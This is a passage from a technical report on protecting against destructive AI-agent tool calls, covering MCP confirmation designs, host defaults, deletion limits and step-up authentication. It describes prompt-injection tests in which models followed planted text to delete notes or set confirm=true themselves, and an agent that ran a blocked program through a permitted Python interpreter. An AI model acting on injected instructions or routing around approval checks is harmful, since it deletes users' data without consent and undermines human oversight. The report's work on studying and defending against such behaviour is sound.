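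The irreversible-action gate prevented almost three quarters of the damaging runs, even though agents with the gate accepted blame more often than agents with either alternative. The evidence rule prevented nearly as many and is much easier to add, but nothing enforces it. The live-signal gate had the lowest rate, but it requires a detector for this particular failure, and a detector built for false accusations might not react to an agent that picks the wrong record.

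Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so a gate that blocked all corrections would score perfectly. The results therefore don't measure how often these gates would delay a needed repair. A firm could estimate this by running a gate in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

### Checks without a model

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured false alarms for a different kind of check, which tests whether a shell command is valid before it runs. The command must have correct syntax, name a program that exists, and use only options listed in that program's help text. Althoubi tried these three fixed rules on 9,930 commands for 482 programs.

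The full set of rules caught 95.8% of invalid commands and refused 10.0% of valid ones. Every wrong refusal came from the third rule, when the check had failed to extract a real option from the help text. The first two rules alone refused no valid commands but caught only half of the invalid ones. A version that ignored one ambiguous type of option reduced wrong refusals to 7.0% and caught just as many errors. The test slightly favored this version, because none of the invalid commands contained an error involving that type of option.

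Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two rules, and issuing a warning when it fails the third. This division also suits destructive calls, since a host can block calls that are certainly wrong and ask the user about those that are only suspicious.

These rules test whether a command is valid, not whether it is destructive, so a correctly written command that erases the wrong folder passes all three. They still prevent some accidents, and the typical check took under 3 milliseconds.

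A second experiment, more directly useful for deletions, is Althoubi's comparison of ways to tell a program which part of a file to change. When an edit named line numbers and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of the edits changed the wrong lines without any error. When an edit quoted the exact text to replace, it either found that text or failed with an error.

The firm can apply this to its delete tool by requiring both the record number and the customer's name. If the model swaps two digits and sends 4127 with the name that belongs to 4172, the two don't match and the tool refuses. The model has to take the name from the employee's request or from its earlier search, because if it looks up record 4127 and copies the name from there, the check will pass even though the record is the wrong one.

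### Many small actions

A threshold rule applies to each call separately, so an agent can make a large change through many small calls. Suppose the firm requires approval for any call that deletes more than 10 records. An agent that deletes 200 records in 20 calls of 10 never triggers the rule. Even without an attacker, an agent may work through a list in batches because the tool's documentation recommends it, or try smaller batches after a refusal that mentions the limit.

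The answer is to limit the total over a period of time as well as the size of each call. The firm might allow 20 deletions in any 24 hours without approval. Before each call, the software does the following:

1. It adds up the deletions from the past 24 hours, including any still in progress.
2. It adds the number in the new call.
3. If the sum is above 20, it holds the call and asks. Otherwise it reserves that number and lets the call run.
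4. If the call definitely failed, it releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear, it keeps it.

If the agent has deleted 12 records in two batches since yesterday afternoon and asks to delete 10 more, the call has to wait for approval because the total would be 22, even though 10 is within the limit for a single call. The approval request should include the total, because an employee who sees only "delete 10 records" can't tell that this is the third batch.

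The reservation in step 3 keeps an agent from exceeding the limit when it makes several calls at once. Without it, two calls that each make 8 deletions could both pass the check while the total is 12, then run and bring it to 28. The software has to check and reserve in one operation that no other call can interrupt.

The system should also count deletions over the previous 24 hours. If the count resets at midnight instead, an agent can delete 20 records just before midnight and 20 more just after. To keep a moving count, the software has to store the time of each deletion.

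The total has to cover every route to the same effect. An agent can get around a per-session count by starting new sessions or handing work to other agents, and a count for the delete tool alone leaves out deletions made through a database query. The service that holds the records is the best place to keep the total because all these calls end there. For payments, the firm should limit both the number of payments and their sum, since many small payments and one large one are different risks.

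A daily limit on total deletions doesn't stop a single small deletion that matters a great deal. An agent that stays just below the limit every day can also remove a lot over a month, though a second limit over a longer period helps with this. Neither limit stops an agent from combining different kinds of permitted steps to produce a forbidden result, such as copying a secret into a folder and then publishing the folder.

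## Whether anyone is asked before a destructive call

Recognising a destructive call helps only if a program then stops the call and asks a person to confirm it. In MCP, the host can prompt the user before it forwards a call, or the tool server can send the user a question through the host. *When Neither Side Confirms* examined the code of both and found that neither asks by default in most pairings of an open-source host application with a destructive tool.

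### How MCP divides the task

The current Model Context Protocol specification, from July 2026, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that hosts ask before sensitive operations and show the user the arguments. These are recommendations ("SHOULD"), not requirements ("MUST"), and the specification does not require any particular way of involving the user. A list of principles on the protocol's website is stricter, stating that users must explicitly consent to all operations, but the protocol does not enforce this.

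The server's way of asking is elicitation, which Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) introduced in June of that year. At first, a server opened its own request to the host in the middle of a call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaced this with two separate calls. For the office firm's duplicate record, the exchange goes like this:

1. The host sends the call to delete record 4172, along with a statement of the kinds of elicitation it supports.
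2. The server returns a result marked "input required" instead of deleting anything. The result contains a question for the user and usually some text, called the request state, that only the server can interpret.
3. The host shows the question, makes clear which server asked it, and lets the user accept, decline or dismiss it.
4. The host sends the call again with the user's answer and the unchanged request state.
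5. The server checks both and deletes the record only if the user accepted.

A server can mistake a user's response for approval. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), closing the dialog counts as "cancel", so a server that checks only for an explicit "decline" would treat a closed dialog as approval. If the server sends the user to a web page to confirm, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check its own records to see whether the user finished there.

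A server must not send a question to a host that hasn't declared support for elicitation. The specification also requires servers to handle a host that fails to process a question, but it has no rule on whether the server should then run or refuse the call.

The server can tell whether the host supports elicitation, but not whether the host has already asked the user. The host can read a tool's annotations, but it can't tell that the server will request confirmation until the request arrives. The user has to answer twice if both programs ask, and the call runs without confirmation if each leaves the question to the other.

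Some server developers rely on the client to confirm destructive calls. *When Neither Side Confirms* describes a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server, from the official registry, requests confirmation before deleting a whole database but goes ahead if the host can't relay the request. Two popular applications, Cline and LibreChat, neither relay such requests nor prompt by default, so with either one the deletion runs without anyone's approval. The documentation of OKD, a platform for running software in containers, has a heading about human-in-the-loop "enforcement", but the text beneath it only recommends that users assess the agent's proposed action in their MCP client.

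### Five tiers of server confirmation

*When Neither Side Confirms* sorts destructive tools by what the server does under its default settings. The last column gives the study's estimate for the official registry.

| Tier | What the server does | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs the call; the tool has no destructive annotation | 70% |
| Label only | Runs the call, but annotates the tool as destructive | 20% |
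| Model-settable | Runs the call if the model supplies a confirmation argument or token | 8.9% |
| Fail open | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the call | 0.2% |
| Fail closed | Refuses unless a person has approved, through elicitation or another channel such as a web page | 0.5% |

In a common design, the delete tool has an argument called `confirm`. If a call omits it, the server rejects the call and returns an error message that `confirm=true` is required. But the model fills in every argument, including this one, so it can read the error and retry with `confirm=true` without the user ever seeing the message.

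If the server returns a confirmation token with the preview, the model can send the token back itself without anyone being asked. IETF's *CHEQ* (2025), a draft protocol for human confirmation, therefore requires that the protocol "must not depend on the LLM itself". A confirmation argument can still lead the model to re-evaluate the call, and a preview can expose a mistake, but neither ensures that a person is asked unless the approval arrives by a route the model can't use.

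### What the sampled servers do

The study started with 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry. It kept the 17,554 that were public, written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, and neither archived nor copies of other projects. It then selected the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random, and analyzed their code without running it.

A rule-based program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. The researchers excluded 100 used to develop the program and sampled 366 of the rest, taking extra from the rare tiers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon independently labelled each sampled tool. They agreed on whether it was destructive for 89% of tools and on its tier for 95%. Claude Opus 5.5 settled the disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools.

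The sample overrepresents popular repositories and rare tiers, so the researchers weighted each labelled tool by the number of tools it represents. Each of the 800 random repositories represents about 21.7 repositories (17,354 divided by 800). In those 800, the program had provisionally placed 404 flagged tools in the "none" tier, and the models labelled 71 of them, or about one in 5.7. Each of those 71 tools therefore represents about 123 tools (21.7 times 5.7). A labelled tool from the same tier in the 200 most popular repositories represents only about 7.

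Two people checked 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. They agreed with the models on the tier of 58. They also agreed with the models on whether a tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had labeled an action destructive that the people judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools counted as destructive. In another test, both models gave the right tier to 24 tools in copied repositories, 20 of which the researchers had altered, and to 30 servers written for the test.

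An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82 to 95%). This figure combines the "none" and "label only" tiers. It depends heavily on the 40-repository check described earlier, in which the program missed most of the destructive tools. None of the missed tools prompted a person to confirm. Leaving out any one of the 40 repositories keeps the estimate between 87% and 91%, so the total is fairly robust. The split between the two tiers is much less certain, with an interval of 43 to 88% for "none".

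Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, and the researchers read all 36. They found 168 tools in 19 repositories that by default ask before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools fall back to a confirmation the model can supply, 30 proceed without confirmation, and 38 refuse.

A server can also mix these responses. The tool server from Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools, asks for confirmation before it creates, updates, executes or deletes anything. Harness' *Approvals and safety* explains that if the host doesn't support elicitation, the server blocks deletions but lets the other three operations proceed. This prevents the most obvious damage, but an update or an executed operation can be just as hard to reverse. This behavior also contradicts the opening of the same page, which states that the server blocks any change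 it can't get confirmed.

The documentation of django-stateless-mcp, a library for building tool servers, makes a more useful distinction for hosts that can't relay a question. A tool that only needs help filling in a form should continue with the values it has, but a tool that needs confirmation to delete a customer should never delete without it. Harness's server would meet this standard if it also blocked updates and executions that can't be undone.

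### What hosts do by default

The study covered 41 open-source hosts, mostly the projects with the most stars in each category. Twenty-five are finished applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 are agent SDKs, which are code libraries for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation of each host. A second agent from another vendor independently traced 20 of the hosts and found the same outcome for all of them.

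Seven applications prompt the user before ordinary calls: VS Code, Gemini CLI, Kimi Code CLI, Continue, Zed, Crush and Jan. Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to determine whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a classifier. The other 32 hosts (16 applications and all 16 SDKs) have no approval step by default.

Some of the 32 have narrower checks. LobeHub, for example, prompts for confirmation on certain shell commands and on paths to files that hold credentials, but not on an ordinary delete call. Seven of the SDKs have a dedicated approval option that a developer can turn on, five have a general hook that runs before each call, and four have neither.

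Labeling a tool as destructive made no difference to an ordinary call on 39 of the 41 hosts, because the hosts that prompt the user do so with or without the label and the others ignore it. The exceptions are Codex CLI and Qwen Code's classifier, which the researchers left out of this comparison.

Of the 32 hosts without an approval step, only 6 show a server's questions to the user (elicitation) by default. On the other 26, a fail-open tool, which proceeds when it can't ask the user, runs without approval.

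### Pairing tools with hosts

To estimate how often a person is asked, the researchers paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 41 hosts. They decided each pair as follows:

1. If the host prompts for that tool, the pair counts as approved by the host.
2. If the host doesn't prompt but the server asks through its own channel, such as an approval web page, the pair counts as approved through the server.
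3. If the server asks through elicitation and the host shows such questions by default, the pair also counts as approved through the server.
4. If the server uses elicitation but the host doesn't show the question, a fail-closed tool refuses and any other tool runs unapproved.
5. A tool that never asks a person runs unapproved.

Suppose the firm's delete tool requests confirmation through elicitation and fails open, so it deletes the record if it can't ask. VS Code prompts the user itself. Goose doesn't prompt, but it shows the server's question. Cline does neither, so the tool deletes the record without anyone's approval. If the three hosts are weighted equally, deletions would go unapproved in one of the three host-tool pairs.

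Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs were unapproved. The host prompted for approval in 31.9%, the server asked for approval in 2.9% and refused the call in 0.4%, and Qwen Code's classifier accounted for the other 3.9%. The unapproved share is close to the 64% of applications with no approval step because servers rarely change the outcome.

The figure therefore depends on which hosts are on the list. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the unapproved share fell to 47.5%. They relied on documentation for these seven because they couldn't read the code. With all 41 open-source hosts, including the SDKs, the share was 74.9%. The figure for applications is more informative, since people use an SDK only through what a developer builds with it, and that developer may add an approval step.

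The 60.7% figure counts every host and pairing equally, regardless of how many users each has, so it is not the share of real deletions that run without approval. The study also didn't test whether people read the prompts, or whether an approval covers the arguments that actually run. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) audits ten agent runtimes for the second problem.

### Injected deletions through four SDKs

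The researchers also ran some hosts against a stub server, a small test program whose delete tool removes notes from a list held in memory. When asked to delete one note, the coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted it without a confirmation prompt. Crush and Codex CLI showed an approval dialog, and cancelling it prevented the call. When run without an interactive user, Codex CLI refused the call because nobody could approve it.

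In the injection test, the user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one. The listing tool returned the notes' titles followed by a planted instruction to delete another note. The researchers wrote this instruction in four styles and ran each style five times on each of the four SDKs, for 80 runs per model and server setup. They compared a server that only labelled its delete tool as destructive with one that required the argument `confirm=true`. The planted text mentioned that argument in half of the runs on the second server.

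| Model | Label only | Argument required, not mentioned | Argument required and mentioned | Total of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four models carried out the injected deletion in 479 of their 960 runs. Including DeepSeek, the rate was 479 of 1,200, or about 40%, which is a fairer summary because it counts the model that resisted. The choice of SDK made little difference, with each executing between 105 and 126 injected deletions in those 960 runs.

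On the label-only server, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded, so the note was safe only if the model didn't try to delete it. Requiring `confirm=true` reduced the number of deletions to 127 when the planted text didn't mention the argument, but the number rose to 172 when the text named it. DeepSeek never followed the planted text, but when carrying out the deletion the user had asked for, it set `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without waiting for the server to ask for confirmation.

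All five models are low-cost, and the only task was a simple one on a stub server, so these rates don't predict how often a leading model would delete something in a real system. But the runs show that neither a label nor a confirmation argument reliably stops the call once a model makes it.

### What other defaults would change

The researchers recalculated the pairs under three different defaults. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which the user would still have to answer a prompt, counting only pairs with tools that the researchers' program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive. All figures are for the 25 applications.

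| Default | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User is asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

**Relaying elicitation everywhere.** This helps little because most destructive tools never ask a question that a host could relay.

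A host can **prompt unless a tool is marked safe**, meaning that the tool's author has annotated it as read-only or non-destructive. This default closes most of the gap because the host no longer has to rely on the server. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that carry one of those annotations, either by mistake or because MCP defines "destructive" more narrowly than the study does. Adding the tools that the program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. A host could catch more of them by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, but it would prompt more often.

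This default also raises the rate of prompts about harmless tools from 32.5% to 82.6%, and frequent prompts may lead people to approve without reading. These percentages cover only harmless tools that looked destructive, and they count tools rather than calls, so they don't show how many prompts a user would see in a day. Tool developers could reduce that number by annotating their read-only tools correctly.

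If every server failed closed, no destructive tool would run unapproved, but 71% of pairs would end in a refusal because most hosts don't relay a server's questions to the user (elicitation). Some of these refusals would be pointless. Of the seven hosts that prompt for approval, only VS Code also relays elicitation. In the other six, the user could approve the host's prompt and the server would still refuse because it can't detect that approval. This would happen in 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts.

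The study suggests letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a fail-closed server would refuse only when nobody had been asked. This would remove the pointless refusals, but the server would have to trust the host's declaration. Until MCP supports such a declaration, changing the host's default is the better first step, since it reduces the share of unapproved calls far more than relaying elicitation does and blocks far less work than failing closed.

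### Why other counts differ

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, by Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, draws on a wider search of GitHub. It covers 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers, with GPT-5 mini classifying their code. Only 37.2% had a step that stops a tool call until the user approves it. Far more had a list of enabled tools or servers (77.2%) or kept logs (90.8%). One in five had neither an approval step nor such a list, so the model could call any tool on any connected server.

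The classifier matched the researchers' labels in 96.5% of judgments on a fresh sample of 30 applications, so classification errors probably don't explain much of the difference from other studies. The criteria for counting an application matter more. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* counts an application if its code clearly contains an approval step, whereas *When Neither Side Confirms* counts it only if the step applies to an ordinary call by default. The two studies also differ on the desktop application 5ire. Majeed and colleagues say it asks before each tool call, while *When Neither Side Confirms* lists it as having no approval step. They may have examined different versions or settings.

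The two samples also differ. Nearly a third of the applications in Majeed and colleagues' sample are developer tools or infrastructure, such as programs for testing servers, where an approval step may be unnecessary. The 37.2% is close to the 32% of popular applications (8 of 25) that have a rule-based approval step by default, but the samples and definitions differ too much for either figure to confirm the other.

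Coding agents look much safer in a third count, *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, in which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) rated ten security mechanisms in 40 agents. They confirmed that 30 have a mode that skips approval prompts, but users have to turn it on in 26 of those. Permissions for MCP servers and tools were active by default in 22 of the 29 agents confirmed to have them. They could not resolve many mechanisms in closed-source products because there was too little public evidence.

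A coding agent can prompt before shell commands and still forward MCP calls without asking, so these results don't mean that most coding agents ask before an MCP server deletes something. A user can also grant an MCP server permission once, in a setting, after which every call runs. According to *When Neither Side Confirms*, Cline, Goose and OpenHands, which are all in Zhu and colleagues' sample, have no approval step for ordinary MCP calls.

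*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems with at least one way to approve actions while an agent runs. The count covers what products offer, so it is weak evidence of how they behave under default settings.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of skipping approval. They gave six coding agents, all running the model GLM-5.2, two programming tasks whose files contained misleading instructions, such as a false claim that the agent had to empty a queue. The agents skipped approval in half of the trials, and in the other half another model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered their permission requests in place of a person. The table shows how often checks for harmful effects found harm and how often checks on the requested work passed.

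| Agent | Harm with reviewer | Harm without approval | Work with reviewer | Work without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 100% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 86.7% | 60.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen Code | 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 94.6% |
| All six | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

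With Gemini CLI, the reviewer prevented nearly all the harm and hardly affected the requested work. With Codex CLI it prevented little harm, and with Qwen Code it also blocked half of the requested work. All three agents used the same acting model and reviewer, so much of the difference probably comes from which actions each agent submits for approval and how it responds to a refusal. The averages also depend on the reviewing model's decisions, and a person might block more or fewer actions.

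Other restrictions reduced harm without anyone being asked to approve a call. Zhu and colleagues tested each on its own tasks, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable. Blocking listed dangerous commands reduced harm from 41.7% to 1.3% and slightly improved the requested work. Network isolation reduced harm from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of work checks passed by 24.5 percentage points because some tasks needed the network. Limiting MCP tools reduced harm only from 82.2% to 54.2%, because some remaining tools could still change protected data. In one trial with a list of allowed commands, Qwen Code blocked an unauthorised program, but the agent then ran it through a permitted Python interpreter.

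### Leaving approval to application developers

The makers of agent SDKs have a reasonable case for leaving approval off by default. An SDK has no screen of its own, and its makers can't know whether a user will be there to answer a prompt. If it prompted by default, an unattended job would wait indefinitely. The application's developer knows who can answer, which database the delete tool is connected to and which calls would do serious harm. The developer can also apply one rule to every tool server, so users see consistent prompts and don't have to confirm the same action twice.

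*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system in which policies name the tools that need approval, such as those that write to a database or contact an outside service. After the model writes code for a task, the system scans the code for those tools and, if it finds one, pauses until someone approves. If several policies match, the one with the highest priority applies. A policy can also grant approval automatically, which suits unattended jobs but removes the human check.

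Harness similarly lets whoever deploys its tool server set a risk level below which operations run without a prompt. An individual session can make this limit stricter but not looser. At the loosest setting, even deletions run without confirmation, so Harness advises also restricting which kinds of resource the agent can reach.

If the decision is left to developers, one who never considers it gets no approval step and no warning. The application works normally until a wrong deletion goes through. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. An SDK could apply this by refusing to run tools that aren't marked read-only until the developer has chosen between asking a person, applying a written policy and allowing everything. The developer would need to add only a line of configuration, and unattended jobs could still run under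 a policy chosen in advance.

If the office firm builds its agent with one of these SDKs, it is the application developer, so it has to add the approval step itself. It should then test the finished agent by having it delete something expendable, once with an employee present and once as a scheduled job. The firm can check the server's log to see whether the call arrived before anyone approved it.

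## Fresh authentication before irreversible operations

Even when a host asks for confirmation before a deletion, anyone at the employee's unlocked computer can click "yes". For its riskiest operations, a service can use step-up authentication, which requires new or stronger proof of identity from a user who is already signed in. This works well when people click the buttons themselves but protects less when an agent makes the calls.

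### Why a valid session is not enough

After a user logs in, the service gives their software a session secret, which the software sends with each later request so the user doesn't have to retype a password. The secret shows that someone logged in earlier, but not that the same person is still there. *Session Management*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) digital identity rules, therefore requires services to reauthenticate users periodically, in case someone has walked away without logging out.

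*Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, July 2025 edition), by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, limits both the total length of a session and how long it can stay inactive. According to NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, a session should last at most 30 days at the lowest of three security levels and 24 hours at the middle one, and it must not exceed 12 hours at the highest. The recommended inactivity limit is one hour at the middle level and 15 minutes at the highest.

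An agent can accidentally defeat the inactivity timer. If the service counts every request as activity, an agent working through the evening keeps the session alive after the employee has gone home. The NIST rule refers to activity by the user, so the service should not count the agent's calls. To exclude them, it must be able to distinguish them from the user's, for instance by the agent's separate credential.

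Both timers apply to the whole session. Step-up authentication instead requires a new login when the user attempts certain operations. An employee who signed in at nine can read customer records all day but has to log in again to delete one. NIST warns that people find workarounds when a service constantly asks for credentials, which is a good reason to reserve the extra login for a few operations.

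### The OAuth step-up protocol

OAuth is a standard that lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password. The user signs in at a login server, which gives the application an access token to present to other services. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, also known as RFC 9470, define how a service can refuse a token because the login behind it is too old or too weak. If the office firm used this protocol for its delete tool, a deletion would go like this:

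1. The host sends the call to the tool server with its current access token.
2. The tool server finds that the login doesn't meet its requirements. It refuses with status code 401, the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and a statement of what it requires.
3. The host opens the login server's page in the employee's browser and passes on those requirements.
4. The employee authenticates, and the login server issues a new token that contains, or lets the tool server look up, the time and method of the login.
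5. The host repeats the call with the new token.
6. The tool server checks the new token and deletes the record.

The tool server can use `max_age` to set the longest acceptable time, in seconds, since the user last responded to a login prompt, and `acr_values` to list the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference. The names in that list have meaning only between the services that use them, because the protocol doesn't rank login methods.

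Bertocci and Campbell let each service decide which requests need a new login. In their example, a shop requires a stronger login when a purchase exceeds a threshold, which the shop calculates by a method hidden from the login server. A service can therefore apply the kinds of rules described earlier for recognising destructive calls, including limits on totals.

If the employee can't log in as required, the login server should return an error instead of a weaker token. Otherwise the host could keep fetching the kind of token that the tool server has already rejected. A scheduled job at night fails the same way, since nobody is there to log in.

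### An example with a 300-second limit

Suppose the firm's tool server sets `max_age` to 300 for deletions. Login age is the current time minus the time of the last login.

| Time | Event | Login age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The employee signs in | 0 s | The host receives a token |
| 10:40:00 | The agent requests the deletion of record 4172 | 6,000 s | The tool server refuses and asks for a login |
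| 10:41:10 | The employee signs in again | 0 s | The host receives a new token |
| 10:41:15 | The host repeats the call | 5 s | The tool server deletes the record |
| 10:44:10 | The agent requests another deletion | 180 s | The tool server deletes the record without a prompt |
| 10:47:10 | The host renews its token automatically | 360 s | The time of the login stays 10:41:10 |
| 10:47:20 | The agent requests a third deletion | 370 s | The tool server refuses and asks for a login |

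A token records both when the login server issued it and when the user authenticated (`auth_time`). The renewal at 10:47:10 changed the issue time but not `auth_time`. A tool server that checked the issue time by mistake would treat the user's authentication as ten seconds old and allow the third deletion. It would keep making this mistake for as long as the host kept renewing tokens. If a token has no `auth_time`, the tool server should refuse the deletion.

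A new token does not prove that anyone has just logged in. Many organisations use one login server for all their applications, and NIST notes that this server may confirm a user's identity again from a session that is still open, without asking the user for anything. NIST makes the service that receives the request responsible for deciding whether the login is recent enough.

### Established forms

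GitHub calls its version "sudo mode" after a Unix command that gives a user an administrator's powers. GitHub introduced it to require a password for dangerous actions without asking for one constantly. According to GitHub's *Sudo mode*, the protected actions include deleting an account, adding an SSH key, creating a personal access token and changing an organisation's security settings. Many of these actions give somebody access, which can do more lasting damage than a single deletion.

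A successful login opens sudo mode for two hours, and each sensitive action in that period restarts the two hours. Someone who performs one such action an hour could therefore stay in sudo mode all day. In the 300-second example, the limit runs from the login and later actions don't extend it. A fixed limit is safer for an agent, which could otherwise keep the window open by its own actions.

Centrally managed company accounts generally do not get GitHub's sudo prompt, because GitHub stores no credentials for them. A newer feature, Proof of Presence, sends the user back to the company's login service before a protected action. It is in public preview and so far works only with Microsoft's Entra ID.

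Amazon's storage service, S3, can require authentication for each permanent deletion, with no time window in which an earlier check still counts. S3 can keep old versions of a file, and an owner can turn on a setting called MFA (multi-factor authentication) delete. AWS's *Configuring MFA delete* explains that every request to delete a version permanently, or to change whether S3 keeps versions, must then include a six-digit code from an approved device as well as the usual credentials. A request without the code fails, according to AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket*.

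Only the account's owner can turn on MFA delete, and it doesn't work with S3's lifecycle rules, which manage files automatically. Users have to make these deletions from the command line or a program because Amazon's web console doesn't support them. This is inconvenient for a person but easy for an agent with a shell, so an employee may be tempted to paste their MFA code into the chat and let the agent run the command. The employee should run it personally, because the code doesn't specify which file version to delete and the agent could use it on the wrong one.

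### What an agent inherits

A recent login shows that the user was present, but not that they requested a particular action. An agent that shares the session can also act under that login.

In the example, the employee logged in at 10:41:10 to delete record 4172. If the agent then read a web page with a planted instruction to delete another record, its call at 10:44:10 would pass the age check because the employee had logged in three minutes earlier. A login for another purpose can also pass the check. If the employee signs in at the shared login server at 10:38 to open a calendar, the host can obtain a token at 10:40 that satisfies the 300-second limit, and the employee sees no prompt.

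A shorter limit reduces both risks. Bertocci and Campbell use five seconds in one of their examples, which makes a new prompt almost certain. But the employee's browser, the host and the tool server have only five seconds to finish the exchange, so a slow connection could make the deletion impossible.

Another way to limit the benefit is to keep two tokens. The protocol allows a short-lived token with a high login level, suitable for a single call. Its specification suggests that the client keep the older token for routine work. The host would use the stronger token for the deletion that prompted the login and then discard it. This helps only if the host stores the stronger token where neither the model nor the agent's shell can read it, and ordinary code decides which call may use it. Even then, the token doesn't identify record 4172, so a complete solution also needs a signature over the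 exact call.

Under a related NIST rule, services must not treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may remain valid long after the user has left. NIST also defines authentication intent, which requires the user to respond explicitly to each login request, for example by pressing a button on a security key. NIST's *Glossary* describes this as a defence against malware on the user's device that logs an attacker in without the user's knowledge. An agent that follows planted text is in much the same position, since it runs on the user's machine with the user's access. Requiring a button press stops the agent from logging in silently. But the press confirms only that the user intends to log in, so an employee who expects a prompt for one deletion may press the button for a different one.

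### Which proofs an agent can't supply

A second proof of identity is useful only if someone who has the first can't easily obtain the second. For agents, *Approve What, Exactly?* accepts a proof only if an attacker who controls the agent and everything it can read or write still can't produce it. A password in a file on the agent's machine fails this test, and so does the secret an authenticator app uses to generate codes, if it is stored there.

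Whether an authentication method is independent of an agent depends on what the agent can access. For example, GitHub lets people who sign in through a social account confirm sudo mode with a code sent by email. An agent that only writes software can't get that code, but one that also reads the user's inbox could.

| Method | What it can establish | How it fails with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the agent's chat | Someone with access to the chat agreed | The agent, or anyone else who can write there, may answer |
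| One-time code | Someone has the user's device or code | The agent can pass the code to a different request |
| Passkey | Someone with the user's key responded to this website | The user may not see which action will follow; a key on the agent's machine may be within its reach |
| Approval on a separate device | Someone with the user's phone agreed | The user may approve a request they didn't start or can't identify |

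A reply of "yes" in the chat does not authenticate the person who sends it. It can catch a misunderstanding between the employee and the agent, but it protects against strangers only if they cannot write in that chat.

A one-time code is better because the employee has to fetch it from somewhere, but it works for whoever enters it first. NIST doesn't count typed codes as resistant to phishing, since a fake login page can collect a code and pass it to the real one. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks for a code in the chat can use it on the wrong record if it has confused two records.

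A passkey is a cryptographic key on the user's device that signs a random challenge from the website. It works only with the website that registered it, so a fake page gets nothing it can use elsewhere. The user also has nothing to copy into a chat. However, the device doesn't display what the signature will authorise, as *Approve What, Exactly?* points out. The user relies on the web page for that information, and an agent that controls the browser may control the page too.

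In the fourth method, the request goes to the user's phone by a route that doesn't pass through the agent's browser. The standard for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The application sends the login server a request that identifies the user, and the login server contacts the user's phone. The user authenticates there and approves or refuses. If the user approves, the application receives its token directly from the login server. This suits an agent that works in the background, because the user can be anywhere. It also suits a call centre, where the customer on the line can approve on their own phone.

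An application can include a short message for the phone to display. As with any confirmation, ordinary software should write the message from the call's actual arguments.

Since the application can start a request at any time, an agent stuck in a loop could also send one prompt after another until the employee gives in. GitHub makes careless approval harder by showing digits on its website that the user has to type into its phone app. Someone who didn't start the request can't see the digits, so they can't approve it by reflex. The login server should also limit how many prompts it sends.

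The extra device may add less than it seems to. In its experiments, *Approve What, Exactly?* found no measurable benefit from a phone over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine. That confirmation relies on the machine remaining trustworthy, however, so a phone still helps if an attacker takes over the machine. For the office firm, the sensible order is to have trusted software write the prompt first, and then to move the proof to a device the agent can't reach.

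### When the wrong person confirms

All four methods depend on the system asking the right person. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted shell access. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and held authority over it. Several agents accepted confirmation from the person whose authority was in doubt.

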